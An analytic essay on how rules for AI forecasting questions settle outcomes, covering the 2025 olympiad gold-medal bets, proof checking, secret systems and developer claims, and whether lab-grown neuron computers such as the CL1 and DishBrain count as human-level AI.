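In early 2022, two AI safety researchers published their odds that an AI would win gold at an olympiad by the end of 2025, counting only AIs built before the olympiad in question. Paul Christiano gave less than 8%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the outcome in a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would look for a credible public announcement, and he would accept a company's own grading if it seemed defensible, since correct proofs usually leave little to dispute. If real doubt remained, he would settle the question at his own probability that the answers deserved a gold.

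He was stricter about what could go wrong out of sight:

- "Built before" the olympiad meant that the software was written, the computers existed, and someone had already chosen the settings for the attempt.

- A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. The system could generate many candidate proofs, but it had to choose one itself within the time limit.

- If a company did not reveal how long a system had run, and the design looked as if it would benefit from a great deal of computing, he would assume it had gone over the limit.

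- If the attempt took place within a week of the olympiad, he would give the company the benefit of the doubt about whether it had adjusted the system after seeing the problems. With a longer delay, he would become more suspicious.

These rules called for trust where a lie would be easy to expose, but not where a company could gain by staying silent. They also allowed for late results. The market's price was 45% on July 12 and jumped to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. If the price had stayed at 45% until then, the jump implies that traders thought such an announcement was about 16 times as likely if the market was going to resolve to "yes" as if it was going to resolve to "no". Christiano later confirmed that an AI had won the gold, and the market resolved to "yes".

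The same olympiad gives different dates, or none, under other rules:

| What the rule requires | When the gold counts |
|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest, even if announced later | By July 15, 2025 |
| An announcement by the developer | July 19, 2025 |
| Grading by olympiad coordinators | July 21, 2025 |
| A model that anyone can download | November 27, 2025 |
| A model that the public could use before the contest | Not in 2025 |

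The November date comes from *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (Willison, 2025), which describes a downloadable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with a gold-medal score on the same problems. Forecasters had treated a gold medal for a downloadable model as a separate, later event. At one point the median date on Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026.

The last row gives the rule from Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), which resolved to "no" on July 29. Its author relied on tests in which no publicly available model came close to gold. A commenter suggested waiting in case someone found a better way to prompt those models. The author replied that this was no longer a fair test, because anyone writing prompts could now look up the solutions and steer the model toward them. He offered that if the same prompts,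 unchanged, also took an existing model to gold or close to it in 2026, he would refund "yes" bettors twice what they would have won.

Some people bet on the olympiad without noticing how narrow the rule was. On the betting site Polymarket, people could bet on whether any AI would get a gold medal by the end of 2025, but the rules used two specific AI prize competitions as the source of the answer. After both companies had announced their golds, "no" shares traded at 99.9 cents on the dollar, according to Struct, a site that lists such trades. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the organizers of those competitions to verify the result. Someone who read only the titles would have expected these questions to have the same answer as the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

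### Proofs that anyone can check

In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can remove most of the doubt about whether an answer is correct. In her Scientific American article on the olympiad, the mathematician Emily Riehl imagines getting a letter from a stranger who claims to have proved a theorem. She might need hours to find out whether the proof is brilliant or nonsense. If the stranger had written it for a proof assistant, she would need to understand only the statement of the theorem, and the program would check the rest. The start-up Harmonic published proofs of this kind for five of the six olympiad problems.

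This is why mathematicians could confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day, without access to the model that produced it. In the calculation above, the share of false proofs that pass is close to zero, so even someone who had thought the claim very unlikely should believe it once the proof passes.

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Under Christiano's rules, a company could translate an olympiad question into formal language, but the translation could not meaningfully help a human contestant, and if the question asked for a number, the AI had to find that number itself.

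Checking a proof can also show that a theorem is true without showing who or what proved it. Forecasts about AI usually depend on whether a machine produced the proof, how much help it had, and how much the work cost. Outsiders must rely on the developer's records for those facts, as they did with the olympiad.

No comparable check exists for a claim that a system can do most jobs. A company could publish ten thousand excellent reports, legal briefs and designs, and readers would not know how many bad ones it had thrown away. The claim also covers tasks that nobody has tried yet. To test it, an outsider needs enough access to the system to choose new tasks and watch it attempt them.

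Outsiders can test a model before its public release, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but checking is much simpler once anyone can use the model. In July 2026, according to NDTV, the investor Deedy Das gave that year's olympiad problems to four leading AI models and reported that each scored 42 out of 42. Because he ran the test himself, nobody had to ask what was in a company's prompts.

### Secret systems and late confirmation

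In the original discussion, Yudkowsky noted that rules about access could give the wrong answer about whether an ability exists. A proposed competition for AI at the olympiad required developers to release their system publicly before the first day. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle", because an AI could have the ability without having been released by then. His own prediction was about "the technical capability existing by end of 2025".

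His wording covers systems that nobody outside has heard of, which makes it hard to score. One commenter on Manifold pointed out that a company might keep an AI with a gold medal secret for longer if it thought the system was close to a powerful AGI. This applies even more strongly to human-level AI, because a laboratory might prefer to use it for its own research, or a government might ask the laboratory to keep it secret. LEAP requires commercial availability, so it would count such a system years late or never, even if the system was already changing the world.

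Forecasters should say whether they are predicting that human-level AI will exist or that it will exist and be publicly known, because the two probabilities can differ a great deal. For example, a forecaster might see a 60% chance that a laboratory will build human-level AI by the end of 2049 and, if one does, a 75% chance that the public will know about it by then. Her forecast should be 60% for the first event and 45% for the second.

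Metaculus dates general AI to the first public description of the system, so slow testing doesn't change the date, but a company can make the date later by keeping its system secret. If a company describes its system in November 2049 and testers finish in 2052, the date is 2049. If the company builds the system in 2049 but doesn't disclose it until 2051, the date is 2051.

A question with two deadlines can handle both problems. It might ask whether a system existed by the end of 2049, according to evidence published by the end of 2054. But nobody could score a "no" until the end of 2054, and forecasters would have to estimate how much evidence will be published in those five extra years.

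The evidence would also have to show that the system had not changed in the meantime. Christiano's one-week rule was a rough way to deal with this. A company could do better by publishing a digital fingerprint of the model's files, a short code that would be different if anyone altered them. Testers could later use it to confirm that they had the same model. For a contest such as the olympiad, a fingerprint published before the first day would also show that the problems could not have been in the training data. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about how the model works, so even a secretive company might agree to publish one.

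### Taking the developer's word

The best argument for accepting a developer's statement is that developers are the first to know what their systems can do. A government that wants warning of dangerous abilities can't wait for a product launch, and the people who resolve a forecasting question may never get access to the system. Developers who make specific false claims also risk exposure when customers try the product. In the olympiad case, OpenAI's claim turned out to be true, and a rule that excluded it would have missed a real event or dated it late.

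The first argument against accepting untested demonstrations is that companies use such claims to raise money and sell products, and they choose which successes to show. They can also say things that sound like claims but commit them to nothing, as Brockman did when he spoke of an AGI era.

These arguments apply to different kinds of statement. OpenAI made a precise claim about five problems and published the proofs, so any good mathematician could have exposed a mistake. A statement that a system is "human-level" gives critics nothing to check. Metaculus' rule is more defensible than it first looks, because the developer would have to say that a system can pass four particular tests. If that were false, people would probably find out once they could use the system.

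If a company never released its AI system, a false statement about what the system can do could settle the question permanently. Metaculus could avoid this by treating a developer's statement as provisional until an outsider has repeated the tests, and then using the date of the original statement as the resolution date.

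## Computers that contain living brain cells

GPT-6 Astra and the other leading AI systems run entirely on electronic chips. In 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs introduced the CL1, a computer that also contains living human neurons. It sells for $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. The CL1 can do very little so far. But if a later machine of this kind could do everything a person can, forecasters would disagree about whether it was human-level AI, and few definitions would resolve the disagreement.

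### How a biohybrid computer works

Researchers make the human neurons in these machines from a small sample of blood or skin, not from brain tissue. They turn some of the sample's cells into stem cells and grow neurons from those, as Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* explains. The neurons live on a chip covered with electrodes and form connections with one another. Each electrode can stimulate nearby neurons with a small electrical pulse and record the pulses, or spikes, that the neurons produce.

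Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe the computation as three steps in a row:

y = d(b(e(x)))

Here x is information about the task, such as the position of a ball. Software encodes it as a pattern of pulses (e), the neurons respond with spikes (b), and software decodes the spikes into an action y, such as moving a paddle up. The electrodes then deliver feedback, a further set of pulses that depends on how well the action worked. Feedback changes how the neurons respond, so the same x may lead to a different y next time. If the score improves as a result, the culture has learned.

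Cortical Labs sends the neurons predictable pulses after a good move and random ones after a bad move. This follows neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that neural systems act to keep their input predictable. The blog post *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* suggests a simpler mechanism, in which connections between neurons strengthen when the same inputs and outputs keep occurring together. Random pulses would disrupt this repetition, so the culture would drift toward behavior that brings predictable ones. In Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*, neuroscientist Takuya Isomura said it was not yet clear whether predictability or some other feature of the signals made the difference.

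### DishBrain and the game of Pong

Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) describe the best-known experiment in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. Their system, DishBrain, connected cultures of human or mouse neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to intercept a ball. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate indicated its distance. Spikes in some regions of the chip moved the paddle up, and spikes in others moved it down. The cultures received regular pulses for a tenth of a second after a hit and unpredictable pulses for four seconds after a miss.

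Kagan and colleagues ran 399 sessions and compared the first 5 minutes of play with the last 15. For comparison, they included chips with no cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a simulated paddle that moved at random. Only the cultures that received information about the ball improved. In a further 486 sessions, cultures that could sense the ball but got no feedback did not improve, which is good evidence that the feedback mattered.

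The improvement was small. These are approximate averages, as the blog post reads them from the paper's charts:

| | Without learning | Neurons after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Hits before a miss | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Balls missed without a single hit | 50% to 55% | 48% to 50% |
| Rallies of more than three hits | 4% to 10% | 10% to 12% |

The neurons returned the ball about once before missing it. A program with one rule, to move the paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, would probably play almost perfectly. Kagan and colleagues wrote that "generalized" biological intelligence of this kind might, in theory, arrive before AGI because biological systems are so efficient, but the Pong results don't support that forecast.

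### Brainoware

Brainoware, developed by Feng Guo's group at Indiana University, combines conventional circuits with a brain organoid, a small three-dimensional clump of lab-grown neural tissue (Tozer, 2024, *'Biocomputer' combines brain tissue with silicon hardware*). The group published its results in December 2023.

Brainoware works by reservoir computing. Electrodes deliver a signal to the organoid, which turns it into a complicated pattern of activity, and a simple program called the output layer learns to interpret the pattern. Guo explains that the researchers train this layer and that conventional hardware handles the input and output. In one test, the system had to tell eight speakers apart using 240 recordings. Its accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% with training, according to the review *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*. Guessing would give 12.5% if each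 speaker had the same number of recordings.

This shows that brain tissue can do part of a computation, but not that the computation needs brain tissue. *An Overview of In Vitro Biological Neural Networks for Robot Intelligence* points out that, in theory, any physical system can serve as the reservoir if it responds to signals in a complex enough way and its memory of them fades. A larger organoid might not help much with today's hardware, since flat electrodes reach only the neurons on its surface.

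### Who was playing Doom?

A CL1 can hold about 800,000 neurons and keep them alive for up to six months. In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 neurons on a CL1 playing Doom, a three-dimensional shooting game. The character wandered about, fired its weapon and died often.

The neurons had a lot of help from software. A learning algorithm took in the state of the game and chose which pulses to send to the culture, and a second program turned the resulting spikes into moves. The algorithm might therefore have been learning to play by itself, with the neurons only relaying its choices unreliably. Sean Cole reports in *doom-neuron*, the project's public code and notes, that learning stopped when he replaced the neurons' spikes with noise or silence, and that scores kept improving after he froze the part of the software that chose the pulses. He gives no figures for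 either result. Scientific American reports that the hybrid outperformed the algorithm on its own, also without giving scores, but the blogger could find no such test.

In *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, Buntz (2026) ran an outside test of Cole's code, using software instead of living neurons to produce the signal. In the main set of runs, the player passed a modest score in 27% of games with the signal intact, 7% with noise in its place, and 8% with silence. The test shows that the decoder depends on its input. It also shows that a system without living cells can do better than the noise and silence controls, so beating those controls doesn't prove that neurons are learning.

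### Grids, robot dogs and linked cultures

Zhou and colleagues, from Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe, designed a more careful experiment. Their cultures steered a simulated agent around a grid of 36 squares in search of food. The cultures received information only about whether the smell of food was strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind, and they could move the agent forward or turn it left or right. The researchers tried 1,296 combinations of pulse settings on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours and found 12 combinations that consistently produced learning.

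The encoding and decoding software stayed fixed during each trial, so it could not learn the task. The improvement disappeared when the researchers used the fluid that neurons grow in without the neurons, or scrambled the link between spikes and moves. These results are much stronger evidence that living cells can learn than the Doom video is.

The best cultures also scored 18% to 25% higher than a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard learning algorithm. But both had only 150 steps to learn, and algorithms of this kind usually need many thousands. A program that turned toward the smell and moved forward would have needed no learning. Zhou and colleagues reasonably left out such programs because they wanted to compare learners, but this makes the result weak evidence of how useful the cultures are.

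In late October 2026, Cortical Labs presented HIVE, which links 15 CL1s. Edwards (2026), in *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers*, reports the company's preliminary results on a similar grid task. A DQN scored about 32% of the maximum score, the best single CL1 scored 40%, a group of CL1s that chose moves together scored about 70%, and a group that divided the work among specialists scored about 80%. In a separate test of symbol recognition, linking seven units raised accuracy from about 80% to 99%.

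Much of that last gain may come from simple voting. If seven units are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right about 97% of the time. A fair comparison on the grid would use a group of DQNs, because almost any unreliable learners can do better as a group than alone.

Other demonstrations from the same month are about as simple. Neurons directed a robot dog to a target on a simple map, though Nield (2026, *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*) writes that the technology is not yet particularly fast or efficient. At the University of Bristol, brain organoids identified Braille characters with up to 83% accuracy when researchers combined the organoids' signals (McRae, 2026, *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*).

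The machines also have far fewer neurons than a human brain. A rack of 20 CL1s began operating in Singapore in August 2026. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives a total of 16 million neurons, which would mean every unit was full. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) gives about 200,000 per unit, or 4 million in all. A human brain has about 86 billion, more than 5,000 times the larger figure. *The Biological Data Center* also notes that nobody has published a benchmark to support the claim that the rack saves energy.

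None of these devices is close to general ability. They can steer toward a target, hit a slow ball about once before missing, and tell a few signals apart. Ordinary software does these tasks better. None of the experiments required a culture to follow an instruction or plan several steps ahead.

### What the existing rules exclude

The 2002 rules for the Kurzweil-Kapor wager on the Turing test address this problem. Kurzweil defines a "Computer" as any form of nonbiological intelligence, which may include nonbiological emulations of neurons but not a biological human or biological neurons. A CL1 therefore can't enter, but software that copied a whole human brain in detail could.

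The wager also defines "Human", a term that covers the judges, the people the computer competes against, and the committee in charge. None of them may have intelligence enhanced by a machine, whether a neural implant or an external computer, or be genetically enhanced beyond the human level of 2001. Kurzweil later recalled that the rules took months of discussion and that even defining "machine" and "human" was not straightforward. The two sides had to decide whether a judge's brain could have any nonbiological thinking processes and whether the machine could have any biological parts.

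Without a clause like this, the bet would have been pointless, because Kurzweil could have connected a person to the terminal, called the combination a machine, and passed. Excluding every neuron is stricter than necessary to prevent this, but the rule is easy to apply.

The ban on external computers has become harder to apply, because nearly everyone who could serve as a judge in 2029 will have used search engines and chatbots for years. The committee will presumably apply the ban only during the interviews, since a broader reading might leave no eligible judges.

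Metaculus' question about general AI doesn't mention neurons, but it asks for a "single unified software system", wording that Manifold copied. A brain emulation could qualify because it is software, but a person with an implant is not software. The CL1 is harder to classify. Cortical Labs calls it a "code deployable biological computer", and much of it is software, but whatever a culture learns is stored in its cells. A developer might argue that the cells are just equipment, like the robot arms that the question allows for the model car test. That argument seems weak if the cells make the decisions, but it would be fair if they only recognized smells for a language model. The software requirement probably wasn't written with neurons in mind, so the question's administrators would have to decide.

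HLMI requires "unaided machines", which rules out a person who helps but not a piece of tissue inside the machine.

### Five cases and four ways to draw the line

Suppose each system in the table below can do everything a human professional can, at a competitive price. The table shows whether it would count as human-level AI if the definition required it to have no living neurons, to be made by people, or to still work without its living part. The last column shows whether it should count in a forecast about jobs.

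| | No living neurons | Made, not born | Works without the living part | Forecast about jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in a dish, with a chip | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Large brain organoid with a language model | No | Yes | Depends on the model | Yes |
| Brain emulation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Person with an implant | No | No | Depends on the implant | No |
| Person working with AI | No | No | Depends on the AI | No |

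A rule about what a system is made of, like the wager's, is the easiest to check, because an inspector only has to find out whether the system contains neurons, not what they do. But a single culture of neurons would disqualify an entire data center, even if the culture only supplied random numbers. A rule that allowed a small amount of tissue would avoid this, though someone would have to choose the amount, and the number of neurons is a poor measure of how much they contribute.

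A system's origin is closer to what "artificial" ordinarily means. People make a CL1, but they don't make a person with an implant in the same sense. The cells in a CL1 may still have come from a person. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the neurons that played Doom came largely from Hon Weng Chong, then the chief executive of Cortical Labs, although not from his brain. That shouldn't matter, because people arranged the cells and connected them to the chip, and nobody would say that Chong was playing.

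Brain emulation is hard to classify under a rule about origin. Engineers would have made the software, but its abilities would be copied from a person who gained them by growing up and going to school. Someone who wants to know whether people can design intelligence might therefore exclude an emulation, while an employer would hardly care where its abilities came from.

Researchers can test whether the tissue or the rest of the computer does the work by disconnecting the tissue and seeing what the system can still do, as Zhou and colleagues did with their cell-free fluid. The same test applies to a person working with AI. For example, the mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis announced in November 2026, and it would be useful to know how much of the proof Claude could have produced alone.

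The results can be hard to interpret when the parts depend on each other. For example, a hybrid might score 90 on a test where its software alone scores 60 and its tissue alone scores 0. Removing the tissue lowers the score by 30 points and removing the software lowers it by 90, for a total of 120, which is more than the hybrid's score. One standard way to divide the credit, the Shapley value, averages what each part adds when it is included first and when it is included second. The tissue adds 0 if included first and 30 if second, so it gets 15 points. The software adds 60 or 90, so it gets 75. But there is no obvious percentage of credit at which a machine stops being AI.

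A question writer can avoid dividing the credit between living and nonliving parts by requiring the system to pass with all living parts disconnected. If it passes, nobody has to decide whether tissue counts. But this rule excludes every hybrid that needs its neurons to pass, so it gives the same result as the rule about material in the cases people are most likely to argue about.

The remaining approach starts from the purpose of the forecast. Someone worried about jobs should count any hybrid that firms can buy instead of hiring people. They should not count a person with an implant, who is still a worker and needs a wage. An emulation would also be a borderline case if the law entitled it to pay.

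How quickly a system can multiply matters to people worried about losing control of AI. Software can be copied in minutes, but human neurons took about 90 days to mature in the grid experiment, and a culture on a CL1 lasts up to six months. Nobody has shown how to copy what one culture has learned into another. A dangerous hybrid could therefore spread only slowly unless its software could work without the tissue.

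### The case for counting hybrids, and the case against

The best reason to count hybrid machines as human-level AI is that they could have the same effects as machines without living cells. If they did every job better and more cheaply than people in 2045, it would be absurd to score a forecast of human-level AI as wrong because the machines contained cells. The survey *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2026) notes that the human brain is the only known large biological network capable of robust, lifelong learning. No chip has matched this ability, which the brain achieves on about 20 watts. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a zero for storing new memories, so living tissue might supply something that software lacks.

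One argument against counting hybrids is that a machine made of human brain tissue could, in principle, meet a "human-level" standard too easily. A complete human brain already has human-level intelligence, and keeping one alive in a tank would be an achievement in medicine rather than in AI. The more closely a hybrid resembles a brain, the less its success shows about what people can build. Forecasters also base their estimates on trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores, which don't help much in predicting when somebody will grow a large working organoid, so a question that includes hybrids combines two forecasts that need different evidence.

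Both arguments are sound, but the one about effects is stronger for forecasts about jobs or the economy, while the one about evidence is stronger for forecasts about the progress of AI research. Neither is a reason to count a person with an implant. If a definition allowed that, someone could satisfy it just by connecting a person to the terminal.

### How much the clause matters for 2050

A clause on whether computers containing living neurons count changes the outcome only if such a hybrid qualifies by 2050 and no purely electronic system does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that an electronic system will qualify by then and, in the other 40% of cases, a 2% chance that a hybrid will. Counting hybrids raises her forecast by 0.4 × 2%, or 0.8 percentage points. To raise it by 5 points, she would have to give hybrids a 12.5% chance of qualifying when no electronic system had. That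 seems far too high, because hybrids are now learning to cross a grid of 36 squares.

The most capable hybrid would probably also contain a very strong AI model, so it would likely arrive at about the same time as an electronic system that doesn't need the cells.

Emulation looks unlikely to come first either. In late October 2026, Metaculus showed a 0.5% chance, based on 92 forecasters, that mind uploading will happen before AGI, and a 4.5% chance that it will have happened by five years after AGI. Mind uploading means transferring a person's mind to a computer, which would require emulating that person's brain, so these figures don't cover dishes, organoids or implants. The 0.5% may be low partly because a working upload might itself count as AGI, in which case it couldn't arrive before AGI.

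The rule on people who use AI matters much more, because such people already exist. If a forecast counts a person and an AI together as "AI", a company could claim human-level AI today by hiring a good professional and buying an AI subscription. If the human in the comparison may use AI, a machine may never outperform them, because a person who can pass on the machine's answer will do at least as well on any task that consists of giving answers, although more slowly and at a higher price. The definition of HLMI requires machines to be both better and cheaper than human workers, but does not specify which tools the workers may use.

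The wager bans enhanced humans, which prevents this during the test. LEAP's definition of AGI addresses it by comparing machines with professionals as they performed in 2025. Many professionals were already using chatbots that year, so this standard still depends on whether the work they did with AI counts as their own.
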